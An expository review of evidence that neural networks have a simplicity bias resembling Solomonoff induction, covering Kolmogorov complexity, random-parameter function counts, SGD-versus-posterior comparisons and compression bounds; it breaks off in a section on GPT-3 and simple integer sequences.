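# Do neural networks approximate Solomonoff induction? The evidence on simplicity bias

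## The claim and the theory of simplicity behind it

A neural network computes a function from inputs, such as photographs, to outputs, such as labels. The function depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training, usually by some form of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), changes the parameters in small steps to reduce the error on a set of labeled examples. A network generalizes when it also labels inputs outside that set correctly. Several research groups argue that networks generalize because of a simplicity bias, meaning that they produce functions with short descriptions far more often than functions with long ones. Some of these researchers think this bias resembles Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction from the 1960s that treats every computer program as a hypothesis and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length.

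### The generalization puzzle

Large networks often have many more parameters than training examples, and classical statistical learning theory gives no reason to expect such a model to do well on new data. The theory's guarantees depend on capacity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit arbitrary labels. When capacity is low relative to the amount of data, a function's error on the training set is probably close to its error on new data. This account could still apply to networks if training only ever reaches a small, low-capacity subset of the functions a network can express.

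Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, tested that idea by randomly labeling the training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. An image-recognition network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing would achieve. Trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training, and it got 85.75% of the test images right without the usual safeguards against overfitting and 89.31% in its best configuration. The random labels lengthened training by only a small constant factor. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labeling of n data points with d coordinates each.

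*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains why this result is a serious problem for the classical account. If training could reach only a low-capacity set of functions, the network would have failed to fit the random labels. It did fit them, so low capacity cannot explain why it does well on the real labels.

Many functions fit the training set perfectly but differ on other inputs. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with seven binary inputs and one binary output, which has 128 possible input combinations. If the network is trained on 64 of them, 2^64 functions, about 2 × 10^19, fit the training data. A learner that picks among these functions at random does no better than chance on the other 64 combinations, yet trained networks regularly learn one of the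 rare functions that do well.

The answer examined here comes from *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018). The parameter-function map takes each setting of a network's parameters to the function the network computes. Many settings yield the same function, and some functions occupy a much larger share of the parameter space than others. If the parameters are drawn at random, each function f has a probability P(f) of being the one the network computes. These probabilities form the prior over functions. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that simple functions have by far the highest P(f), and that SGD, which searches the same space, therefore tends to find them.

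This answer contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- *Untrained networks favor simple functions.* This concerns P(f) alone, and anyone can check it by drawing random parameters and looking at the functions that come out.
- *Training preserves the preference.* Valle Pérez and colleagues assume, informally, that SGD samples the parameter settings with zero training error "close to uniformly". If so, a trained network is roughly a draw from the posterior over functions, which is P(f) restricted to the functions that fit the data and rescaled.
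- *The preference resembles Solomonoff's.* This depends on how fast P(f) falls as functions grow more complex, and on what "complex" means.

A network could have a strongly biased prior that SGD then overrides, or a bias toward simplicity that has little to do with Solomonoff induction. Even if all three claims are true, they don't explain why the simple function that fits the data should be the right one. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the classical theory has theorems linking the capacity of a whole class of functions to generalization, but they know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of a single function.

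### Why a learner needs a bias

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in the 1990s, shows why that explanation cannot come from the learner alone. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds, and each kind is either tasty or not. Suppose a learner has seen whether six of the kinds are tasty. There are four possible labelings of the other two. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right under one labeling, one right under two, and neither right under the last, so its average error is 1/2. Wolpert's theorem extends this to any number of inputs. Every learner's accuracy on binary labels it has not seen, averaged over all possible labelings, is 50%.

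The average weights every labeling equally, as if all were equally likely. Each label is then in effect an independent coin flip, and the seen labels carry no information about the unseen ones. Sterkenburg and Grünwald therefore read the uniform average as an assumption that learning is impossible. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, add that almost all labelings drawn this way are patternless, unlike real data, and derive their own no-free-lunch theorem from this.

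Any procedure that maps data to predictions must have an inductive bias, a preference among functions that fit the data equally well, and the bias helps only where it suits the problem. Wolpert later described this geometrically in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), where a learner's performance depends on how well it is "aligned" with the actual distribution of target functions. A preference for simple functions can therefore explain generalization only if the functions people want networks to learn are mostly simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues accept this and appeal to the structure of real-world data.

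### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program, in some fixed language, that outputs x. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a string with the short description "32 repetitions of '01'", while a typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Listing the outputs of a seven-input binary function in a fixed order gives a 128-bit string, and the complexity of that string serves as the complexity of the function.

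Few strings are simple, because there are few short programs. At most a fraction 2^(1−k) of n-bit strings have a program at least k bits shorter than the string itself, so fewer than one in a thousand can be compressed by 11 bits or more.

By the invariance theorem, changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x. This is because a program written in one language will run in another when preceded by an interpreter, whose length is the same for every program. The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for a particular string. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, warns that with a free choice of languages the difference can be "literally anything". An interpreter can easily be longer than 128 bits, so a 128-bit function is short enough for the constant to matter.

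K is also uncomputable, meaning that no algorithm can calculate K(x) for every x. Finding a short program for x proves that K(x) is low, but showing that no shorter program exists would require knowing which shorter programs halt, and no algorithm can decide that in general.

Solomonoff's idea was to choose the program at random. Flip a fair coin for each bit and feed the bits to a universal computer U, one that can run any program. The usual setup admits only programs of which none is the beginning of another, so that the coin flips spell out a given program of length ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ). Adding up all the programs that output x gives the universal prior:

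m(x) = sum of 2^(−ℓ(p)) over all programs p with U(p) = x

Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, consider a string of one hundred 1s. If each bit of the string is chosen by a coin flip, its probability is 2^(−100), about 10^(−30), the same as for any other string of that length. The string is much more likely if the coin flips choose the bits of a program instead, because a short loop can print it. If the loop takes 30 bits, the string's probability m(x) is at least 2^(−30), about one in a billion.

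The mathematician Leonid Levin proved in 1974 that this is close to the whole story. His coding theorem reads

2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x)),

with a constant c that does not depend on x. The left-hand inequality is immediate, since the shortest program for x is one of the terms in the sum. The right-hand one is a real discovery. Countless longer programs also output x, and one might expect them to add up to something large for some strings; Levin showed that all of them together raise the probability by no more than a constant factor. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) draws out a corollary: if a random program has produced x, the chance that it is k or more bits longer than necessary shrinks in proportion to 2^(−k). The dependence on language carries over too, in a harsher form. An additive constant in K becomes a multiplicative one in m, so a shift of 10 bits changes the probability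 by a factor of about a thousand.

Solomonoff induction is Bayesian prediction from a version of this prior for growing sequences. M(x) is the probability that the output of a randomly chosen program begins with x, and the predicted probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), where x1 means x followed by a 1. If the data come from any computable probability distribution μ, the expected squared errors, summed over the infinite sequence, come to at most K(μ) · (ln 2)/2. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that total is at most about 347. No computer can carry out the method, because M, like K, is uncomputable. Philosophers also dispute whether the method's preference for simplicity explains its success.

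Many learners prefer simple hypotheses, but the coding theorem specifies how strong the preference should be, with probability halving for each additional bit of complexity. Mingard and colleagues note that the number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. A prior that falls as 2^(−K) offsets this growth, so each level of complexity gets a similar share of the total probability, even though complex functions are far more numerous. A prior that fell only as 2^(−K/2) would still favor each simple function over each complex one, but a random draw would almost always be complex. Researchers compare neural networks to Solomonoff induction when they find P(f) falling at about the 2^(−K) rate, because random parameters then seem to act like random programs.

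### A bound for ordinary maps

Levin's theorem concerns universal computers, so it does not apply to a network of fixed size, which always returns an answer and cannot run arbitrary programs. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018) worked out a weaker counterpart in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*. It covers computable maps in general, meaning any rule that turns a finite set of inputs into outputs.

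Given the map f and the number of inputs, a program can run through every input and count how often each output x appears to get its probability P(x). A standard code then assigns each output a codeword of about −log₂ P(x) bits, so more frequent outputs get shorter codewords. The codeword and the counting program together describe x. An output produced by one in 1,024 inputs therefore has a description of about ten bits plus a fixed overhead. Frequent outputs must then be simple, at least given the map, but the argument does not show that simple outputs are frequent.

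To get from here to a usable formula, Dingle and colleagues impose five conditions:

- The map has a short description compared with its outputs.
- It has many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities can differ.
- The number of outputs is large.
- The map is nonlinear, because linear maps show no bias toward any output.
- It does not produce many pseudorandom outputs, such as the digits of π, which a short program can generate but which look complex to any practical measure.

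The most important requirement is that the map have a short description. Dingle and colleagues built a map that multiplies a binary vector by a 32 × 32 matrix of random +1s and −1s and keeps only the signs of the results. It was heavily biased, with fewer than 0.1% of the outputs accounting for more than half of the inputs, but the frequent outputs were no simpler than the rest. Which outputs were common depended on the details of the matrix, and a random matrix takes many bits to write down. When they built the matrix by shifting a single simple row, simplicity bias appeared. The random-matrix map resembles a layer of a neural network, but in the parameter-function map the weights are the random input, and the map itself consists only of the architecture, which is easy to describe. Valle Pérez and colleagues rely on this when they apply the bound to networks.

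Since nobody can compute K, Dingle and colleagues replace it with an estimate, K̃, for which they mostly use Lempel-Ziv complexity. This is a measure from data compression that counts the distinct patterns in a string as one reads through it. In the notation of the later papers on networks, the result is the simplicity-bias bound:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK̃(x)+b)

The constants a and b depend on the map but not on x. By default, b is about 0 and a is roughly log₂(number of outputs) divided by the largest value of K̃, so a is usually between 0.1 and 10. Dingle and colleagues call the formula an ansatz, a working assumption that they then test. The theory leaves terms of unknown size that become negligible only for very complex outputs, and it doesn't prove that a compression measure can replace K. The formula did well in tests on systems as different as RNA folding, where a was 0.32, and a model of plant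 growth, where a was 0.13.

If a = 1 and b = 0, the upper bound on the probability of an output with a complexity of 20 bits is 2^(−20), about one in a million. For an output with a complexity of 120 bits, it is 2^(−120). The first bound is larger by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30, and changing b doesn't affect this ratio. The ratio depends strongly on a, however, and with a = 0.32 it drops to 2^32, about four billion.

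These ratios compare upper bounds, and the probabilities themselves may behave differently. A map with no bias, which gives each of N outputs probability 1/N, satisfies the bound everywhere, because even for the most complex output the bound is only as low as about 1/N. Valle Pérez and colleagues write that the arguments "do not prove that maps are biased", only that any bias will follow the formula. A simple output's probability may also be far below its upper bound. Dingle and colleagues expect a random input to usually produce an output whose probability is close to the bound, but they also expect many possible outputs to fall far below it and almost never occur. A follow-up paper, *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, finds that the outputs far below the bound come from unusually simple inputs. Such inputs are scarce, which limits the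 total probability of these outputs.

According to *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*, it "has yet to be determined" in general which systems show simplicity bias. For neural networks, the only way to find out is to draw the parameters at random and count how often each function appears.

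## Which functions untrained networks compute

Valle Pérez and colleagues did this counting with a network that has seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one binary output. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a constant (the "bias term", which is unrelated to simplicity bias). It then passes the result through an activation function, in this case ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Seven binary inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 Boolean functions, or about 3 × 10^38, that the network might compute. Valle Pérez and colleagues checked that their network can express almost all of them.

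### Counting functions

For each sample they drew every weight and bias at random, ran the network on all 128 inputs and recorded the 128 output bits as a string. They did this up to 10^10 times and counted how often each string appeared. Some strings appeared over and over, whereas if every function were equally likely, there would almost certainly be no repeats. The frequencies covered as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. Switching between Gaussian and uniform distributions for the parameters, or changing the width of those distributions, made little difference.

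The complexity measure was a version of Lempel-Ziv that averages the pattern counts from reading the string forwards and backwards, then multiplies by log₂ 128 = 7. The two constant functions get the lowest value, 7. In a sample of 10^8 draws, every high-probability function had low complexity. Other measures gave similar plots, including the size of the smallest Boolean formula for the function and the share of inputs where flipping one bit changes the output. Valle Pérez and colleagues left out functions that appeared only once, because such a function has a measured frequency of 1/N in a sample of N draws, but its true probability may be far lower.

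They also ranked the functions from most to least frequent. The curve follows a form of Zipf's law with no adjustable constants:

P(r) = 1/(r ln 2^128)

Here r is the rank, and ln 2^128 is about 88.7. The top function has a probability of 1/88.7, or about 1.1%, whereas a uniform draw would give it 3 × 10^(−39). The last function has a probability of about 3 × 10^(−41), so the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. A prior of 2^(−K) would give roughly the same distribution, since a function of complexity K has a rank of about 2^K.

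The lowest frequency that 10^10 draws can record is 10^(−10), so the sample covers only about eight orders of magnitude of that range, and the other 31 are extrapolated from the formula. The curve falls below 10^(−10) at around rank 100 million, and the functions up to that rank have only about a fifth of the total probability. If the formula is right, nearly four in five random networks compute a function too rare for the experiment to measure.

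Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019) provide some independent support for the extrapolation in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*. They tried a similar one on the perceptron, a network without hidden layers that outputs 1 when its single weighted sum is positive. Mathematicians know how many Boolean functions of seven inputs a perceptron can express. A power law fitted to the sampled part of the curve predicted 7.63 × 10^9, which is 91% of the true number. For a perceptron with five inputs, where sampling every function is feasible, the rarest functions departed from the power law.

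Counting how often each labeling occurs is infeasible for networks that process images, because 1,000 images in two classes have 2^1000 possible labelings. Valle Pérez and colleagues instead drew the parameters of a four-layer convolutional network 250 times, recorded how it labeled 1,000 images from CIFAR-10, and calculated the probability of each labeling from a Gaussian process, a mathematical model that random networks approach as their layers get wider. They measured complexity by the critical sample ratio, the share of images that have a close neighbor with a different label. The more probable labelings had lower ratios. This is much weaker evidence than the counts, because the probabilities are approximate and the ratio measures how often labels change between neighbors, which is only loosely related to description length. The Gaussian process agreed very well with direct counts, but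 the researchers compared the two only for labelings of ten images.

The same method can estimate how likely a random network is to give 10,000 training images their correct labels. As Valle Pérez and colleagues replaced more of the labels with random ones, the estimate fell by many orders of magnitude. Under the prior, the real labels of these image collections are therefore more probable than random ones, though still very improbable in absolute terms.

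### A proof for the perceptron

In 2019, Mingard and colleagues proved that a perceptron without a bias term is biased toward certain functions. The simplicity-bias bound cannot show that networks have such a bias. Let t be the number of input combinations, out of 2^n, for which the perceptron outputs 1. If each weight is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever its size, every value of t from 0 to 2^n − 1 has the same probability, 2^(−n).

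The proof draws the sizes of the weights first, then their signs. Suppose there are two inputs, with weights of size 1 and 2. If both weights are positive, every input string except 00 gives a positive sum, so t = 3. If only the larger weight is positive, t = 2. If only the smaller weight is positive, t = 1, and if neither is, t = 0. The four sign patterns are equally likely, and each gives a different t. Mingard and colleagues showed that this one-to-one match between sign patterns and values of t holds for any number of inputs.

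With seven inputs, each value of t has probability 1/128. The function that always outputs 0 is the only one with t = 0, so it has the full 1/128. The seven perceptron functions with t = 1 average 1/896 each. Near t = 64, a very large number of functions must share 1/128, so each is typically much less likely. This is a bias toward low-entropy functions. If a function maps a fraction p of input combinations to 1, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), which is 0 for a constant function and 1 for an even split.

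A function with few 1s also has a short Boolean formula, because the formula can list them, so the theorem implies some preference for simplicity. Entropy is a crude measure of simplicity, however, because the string 0101…, which copies one of the inputs, has the highest possible entropy but is about as simple as a function can be. When Mingard and colleagues sampled perceptrons and looked only at functions with t = 64, the seven functions that copy an input were the most frequent. This further preference has been observed but not proved, and it was weaker for uniformly distributed weights than for Gaussian ones.

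For ReLU networks with infinitely wide layers, they also proved that adding a layer never raises the average entropy if the bias terms are absent or vary enough. With very many layers, the two constant functions take almost all the probability, about half each. They found one exception to the preference for low entropy. If the inputs are −1 and 1 instead of 0 and 1, a perceptron without a bias term always gives opposite answers to opposite inputs, so its outputs are split evenly between the two classes, but adding a few ReLU layers restores the preference.

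### When the bias disappears

Yang and Salman (2019), in *A Fine-Grained Spectral Perspective on Neural Networks*, tested whether the bias holds for other activations. They repeated the experiment with erf, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1. In 10,000 draws from a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 40 units, one function appeared more than 10% of the time. That is about ten times the Zipf formula's value for the top function, so the first few ranks evidently depend on the set-up. In the erf networks, repeats were rarer with larger weights, and at a weight variance of 4 no function appeared twice.

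Ten thousand draws without a repeat cannot show that the bias is gone, because even a function a trillion times more probable than average would almost certainly not appear in such a sample. Stronger evidence comes from a calculation that uses the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks. The kernel of this process specifies how strongly a random network's outputs on any two inputs vary together.

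When each input is −1 or 1, any function of seven inputs is a weighted sum of 128 components: a constant, the seven inputs, the 21 products of two inputs, and so on up to the product of all seven. The number of inputs in a product is its degree, and Yang and Salman count low-degree functions as simple. In a random network, each component has a random coefficient whose average square is an eigenvalue of the kernel. Components of the same degree share an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues therefore determine how much of a typical random function comes from simple components and how much from complex ones.

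For a ReLU network with weight and bias variances of 2, the constant component accounts for more than 80% of the total variance. Most of these random networks are nearly constant even before their outputs are rounded to 0 or 1, which explains why the same functions recur. Erf networks without bias terms have no constant component, or any other component of even degree. Most of their variance lies in the seven components that each depend on a single input, and larger weights spread it more evenly across the odd degrees. With 32 layers and a weight variance of 4, all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal, so the outputs are white noise except that opposite inputs must get opposite outputs. There are 64 pairs of opposite inputs, so 2^64 functions meet this requirement, and all of them are equally likely.

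Yang and Salman proved that a weak bias toward lower degrees remains in fully connected networks with any activation. Eigenvalues never increase with degree among the even degrees or among the odd degrees. But they can be equal, as they are in the white-noise case. Complex components can also dominate by outnumbering simple ones, since seven inputs form 35 products of three but only seven single inputs. A function with a high degree can also have a short description. Parity, the product of all seven inputs, has the highest degree but can be computed by a very short program.

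Mingard and colleagues replied in 2019 that the white-noise networks are deep in what physicists call the chaotic regime. In deep networks with S-shaped activations and large weights, the signals from different inputs become less alike with each layer until they are unrelated. With smaller weights or larger bias terms, the signals become more alike and constant functions dominate. The group reproduced both effects with tanh, an activation very similar to erf. ReLU networks do not appear to have a chaotic regime. Mingard and colleagues accept Yang and Salman's counterexample, so the simplicity bias depends on choices that engineers make.

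Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, worked out which choices matter. They drew random weights, evaluated each network on a grid of points, and measured the resulting function by its frequencies, its polynomial order and its compressibility. ReLU networks produced simple functions at every depth and weight scale they tried. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations, complexity rose sharply as depth and weight scale increased. Several other standard components also had an effect:

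- *Residual connections* add a layer's input to its output, so signals can bypass the activation. They kept complexity low for every activation.
- *Layer normalization* rescales the values inside a layer, which removes the effect of weight scale.
- *Gating* multiplies two sets of values together, as attention layers do. It raised complexity even in ReLU networks.

The width of the layers made no difference. Teney and colleagues conclude that neural networks have no inherent simplicity bias, and they suggest that ReLU and the other simplifying components became popular because they suit real data. They also built a network with no bias toward any frequency. Gradient descent can train it, but they found it practically useless.

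A preference for simplicity also hurts performance on some tasks. Teney and colleagues trained networks to add integers modulo a fixed number and report whether the result fell in the lower part of the range. In the harder versions, the answer changes more often as the sum increases. ReLU networks fit the training data on these versions but failed on new inputs. Some networks with other activations learned every version after the researchers tuned a multiplier that biases them toward more complex functions. Networks with different activations failed at every setting, so the right level of complexity is not enough.

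### Varying the bias

ReLU networks are strongly biased toward simple functions whatever their weight scale, so it is hard to tell whether this bias or some other property makes them generalize. Mingard and colleagues note this problem in their 2025 paper and avoid it by using tanh networks with seven binary inputs and ten layers of 40 units. They drew the weights from Gaussian distributions with standard deviations from 1 to 8. At a standard deviation of 1, P(f) resembles that of a ReLU network, and the preference for simple functions weakens as the standard deviation increases.

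They then trained networks at scales 1 and 8 on 64 of the 128 inputs until there were no training errors, and measured the errors on the other 64. They did this from 1,000 random starting points, with a variant of SGD that trains more often on the examples a network gets wrong. On simple target functions, the scale-8 networks made significantly more errors. The gap narrowed for more complex targets, and both did poorly on very complex ones. The scale-1 networks usually learned functions simpler than the target, while the scale-8 networks usually learned more complex ones.

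Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the scale-8 networks, the simplest functions are about 10^25 times more probable than the average function. This bias is too weak to offset the growth in the number of functions, which is roughly 2^K for complexity K. If P(f) falls as 2^(−αK), then P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, changes as 2^((1−α)K). P(K) is flat when α = 1, but when α is smaller it grows with K, and complex functions get nearly all the probability.

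An idealized calculation shows how this affects learning. Suppose the target has a complexity of 30 bits, and every wrong function matches each training label with probability 1/2, so that it fits all 64 examples with probability 2^(−64). With α = 1, the target's prior probability is about 2^28 times the combined probability of the wrong functions that fit, so a draw from the posterior almost always returns the target. With α = 1/2, the wrong functions that fit are together about 60,000 times as probable as the target. The two probabilities are equal when α is about 2/3, or about 0.85 for a 50-bit target. How much weakening of the simplicity bias a learner can tolerate therefore depends on the target and on the amount of data.

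In the samples from untrained networks, P(K) was nearly flat at scale 1 and heavily concentrated on complex functions at scale 8. This measurement largely avoids the sampling problem of the Zipf curve, because complex functions as a group appear often enough to count even though individual ones almost never appear twice in 10^8 draws. The measurement still relies on Lempel-Ziv complexity to sort the functions into levels.

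Mingard and colleagues also discarded every trained network whose function exceeded a chosen complexity limit, this time with 100 training examples. All learners did best when the limit equaled the target's complexity. As the limit rose above that, the error of an unbiased learner, which picks at random among the functions that fit, grew linearly. The error of the scale-1 networks hardly changed, because training seldom produced the more complex functions even when the limit allowed them.

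The account also predicts how trained networks are distributed across levels of complexity. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1−ε)^m. For each level of complexity, Mingard and colleagues averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target and multiplied the average by P(K) from the untrained networks. The result should be proportional to the share of trained networks at that complexity. It matched the main trends for three targets, several training-set sizes and both weight scales, and using one function or 50 instead of five made little difference. This comparison covers only levels of complexity, and it is harder to establish whether SGD finds individual functions at the rates the posterior gives them.

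Changing the weight scale also changes where training starts, which might affect the results independently of the prior. The predictions are evidence against that explanation, since they use no information from training. So is an experiment in which Teney and colleagues started gradient descent from a complex function in an architecture biased toward simple ones. Training did not lead to complex solutions, which suggests that the architecture matters more than the starting point.

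Mingard and colleagues trained tanh networks with layers of 200 units on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, until training accuracy reached 100%. Errors on new images increased with the weight scale and the number of layers, both of which push a network further into the chaotic regime. On MNIST, untrained ten-layer networks produced more complex labelings at scale 2 than at scale 1, as measured by the critical sample ratio. When they randomized 25% and then 50% of the training labels, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank, as it had for complex Boolean targets. The image experiments cannot test whether P(f) falls at the 2^(−K) rate, because the quantitative prediction can't be made for systems this large and the critical sample ratio is not a length in bits.

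## Evidence from trained networks and language models

The prior can explain what trained networks do only if SGD finds functions with roughly their posterior probabilities, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Sampling from the posterior would mean repeatedly drawing parameters at random and keeping only the draws that fit every training example. SGD instead makes a single random draw and adjusts it in small steps, so it might favor functions that are easy to reach over functions that occupy a lot of parameter space.

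### Comparing SGD with the posterior

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, estimated both probabilities for the same functions. In their main experiment, they trained networks on 10,000 MNIST images to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and tested them on 100 images. They counted two networks as computing the same function if both gave the same labels to all 100 test images. By this definition, about 10^30 functions fit the training data perfectly.

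To find out how often SGD reaches each function, they trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 1,024 units from a million random starting points. They stopped each run when training accuracy reached 100% and counted how often each set of test labels came up. For the posterior, they used the Gaussian process for infinitely wide networks, because almost no randomly drawn network would fit 10,000 labels. The Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula when the loss is the squared error, and they drew a million samples from it.

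The two distributions matched closely. The same few tens of functions made up 90% of the probability under both methods. The two methods' probabilities for each of these functions typically differed by less than a factor of ten, although both were at least 10^24 times the average for functions that fit the data. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples covered 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the posterior draws. Average test error was 1.88% for SGD and 1.61% for the Gaussian process.

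Sampling finds only the most probable functions, so Mingard and colleagues used a further approximation to estimate the posterior probabilities of others, which they chose to have a given number of test errors. The probabilities fell roughly exponentially as errors increased. Only about one in 10^25 of the possible functions makes three errors or fewer, but the bias was strong enough for such functions to dominate. They were also simpler, as measured by the critical sample ratio.

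The researchers repeated the comparison with convolutional networks on images of clothing and a text-reading network on movie reviews. They also tried a small dataset of ionosphere measurements and four common variants of SGD. The probabilities remained correlated, though less strongly in some cases, possibly because a different loss function required a rougher estimate of the posterior.

Training settings also affected the error in ways the prior cannot explain. With Adam, a variant of SGD, the error on the digits was 1.13% when each step used 32 images and 2.67% when it used 512. Mingard and colleagues regard such effects as secondary. Random guessing would get half the images wrong, so the prior accounts for most of the improvement and the optimizer for the last percentage point or two.

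Their informal explanation for the match is that if the regions of parameter space belonging to different functions vary in volume by many orders of magnitude, a search from a random starting point will probably end in one of the largest. The match should weaken when the volumes are more alike. To test this, they randomized 20% of the training labels, which makes the posterior less biased. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3% of the posterior draws but only 24.3% of the SGD runs. SGD's average error was 13.4%, more than twice the Gaussian process's 5.8%.

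All these comparisons use test sets of 100 examples or fewer, because doubling the test set roughly squares the number of samples needed. They also use a Gaussian process in place of the network's actual posterior.

### Where the match breaks down

Earlier studies with Gaussian processes had also found that Bayesian and SGD-trained networks perform similarly. Mingard and colleagues mention an exception. A 2020 study by Wenzel and colleagues used Monte Carlo sampling to approximate Bayesian networks of finite width and found larger differences. These could come from the finite width, sampling errors or SGD itself.

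Mingard (2025), in *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, attributes the close match reported in 2020 to the width of the networks. The earlier layers of a network compute features from the input, and the last layer takes a weighted sum of them. In very wide networks of the usual kind, training hardly changes the earlier layers, so the features stay close to their random starting values. The Gaussian process describes this case. Feature learning occurs when training does change the features.

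Most networks in current use can fit their training data only by learning features, because their last layers are usually small compared with the training set. Mingard illustrates this with a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST. Its last layer needed about 1,000 features to fit the training set when the features were frozen at their random values, but only 20 when every layer was trained.

Mingard then compared a two-layer convolutional network with its Gaussian process on a two-class version of CIFAR-10. Their overall scores differed by 1.4 percentage points, but they made mistakes on different images. The Gaussian process misclassified two of the images about 75% of the time, while the trained networks misclassified them about 5% of the time. SGD was therefore not sampling from the Gaussian process's posterior, and Mingard concludes that P(f) "is not sufficient to understand generalisation".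 However, a finite-width Bayesian network could also learn features, so SGD might still sample approximately from that network's posterior, which the experiment did not calculate.

Trained networks with a weak simplicity bias depart from the posterior in a different way, by making fewer errors than single draws from it do on average. Mingard trained five-layer tanh networks on MNIST with a weight scale of 5, well into the chaotic regime. A single draw from the Gaussian process's posterior got 41% of the test images wrong on average, but the trained networks got only 9.8% wrong. A majority vote over many posterior draws would have given almost the same labels as the trained networks, so training evidently found the center of the posterior without the noise in individual draws. Mingard's explanation is that gradient descent learns the strongest patterns first, which in effect reduces the initial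 randomness. In this case, an estimate based on the prior alone would have overstated the error rate by a factor of about four.

These results limit the claim that training preserves the prior's preference, but they do not show that generalization comes from SGD. Goldblum and colleagues cite studies in which networks generalized well without SGD's random sampling of examples, and even without gradients.

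### Compressible labels

Goldblum and colleagues start with the data and treat a classifier as a way to compress its labels. If the classifier gives the correct label a probability of p, that label can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits, so good predictions produce a short code. The total also includes the length of the classifier, which is needed to decode the labels. Random labels are almost always incompressible, so any classifier that predicts them well must be long.

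Their no-free-lunch theorem makes this precise. For n examples with random labels from C classes, with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier h satisfies

CE(h) ≥ ln C − (ln 2 / n) · (K(h) + 2 log₂ K(h) + log₂(1/δ) + c)

CE(h) is the cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the correct labels. Uniform guessing over C classes gives a cross-entropy of ln C. The constant c depends on the programming language. With a million examples in two classes, guessing gives 0.693. If c is small, a classifier that takes 1,000 bits to describe can improve on that by only about 0.0007. The theorem still allows a large network to memorize the labels. The 50,000 random labels in CIFAR-10's training set contain about 166,000 bits, which fit easily into the 1.6 million parameters of the network that Zhang and colleagues trained.

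This theorem about data holds for every learner. To show that real labels are different, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a range of tabular datasets. They counted the bits needed for the labels, the network's parameters and the decoding program. In most cases the total was far smaller than the raw labels, so the labels are almost certainly not random.

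They then gave tabular data, including records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, to a small convolutional network designed for images. Each column of the table became a pixel. Convolutional networks look for patterns among neighboring pixels, and the neighbors here were arbitrary, but the network still predicted well. Goldblum and colleagues explain this with a bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

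true error ≤ training error + √((K(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here K(h) is the length of the shortest self-delimiting program for the trained network, and any compressed version of the network gives an upper limit on it. If a network trained on 100,000 examples compresses to 4,000 bits, then with 99% confidence its true error is at most 12 percentage points above its training error. On the tabular data, the bounds were close enough to the measured errors to account for most of the network's performance.

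The bound holds no matter how the network was found, so it shows that simple functions suffice for these tables. It is weaker evidence that ordinary training tends to find them. To get short descriptions, Goldblum and colleagues restricted training to random subspaces of at most 2,000 dimensions and rounded the parameters, and both steps force the network to be compressible.

In another experiment, Goldblum and colleagues added a preference for simplicity by hand. They blended the outputs of GoogLeNet, a small image network, with those of a large vision transformer, and penalized the weight on the transformer. GoogLeNet alone scored 93.8% on CIFAR-10 and 69.8% on the much larger ImageNet collection. The transformer alone scored 72.0% and 81.1%, and the combination scored 93.9% and 81.1%. On CIFAR-100, the combination scored about three points lower than GoogLeNet alone. The experiment supports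 simplicity as a design principle, but it does not show what bias networks have without such a penalty.

### Language models and simple sequences

Language models can be compared more directly with Solomonoff's prior because they assign a probability to every sequence. Goldblum and colleagues tested several sizes of GPT-3 on integer sequences generated by small formulas. Each formula combines the number 2 and the position i, counted from 0, using addition, multiplication and integer division. For example, (2 + i) × i, which has two operations, produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. Each formula can be written as a tree of operations, and the complexity of a sequence is the length of the shortest code for a tree that generates it. They listed all trees up to a fixed size and measured the probability GPT-3 gave to the first 30 digits of each sequence.

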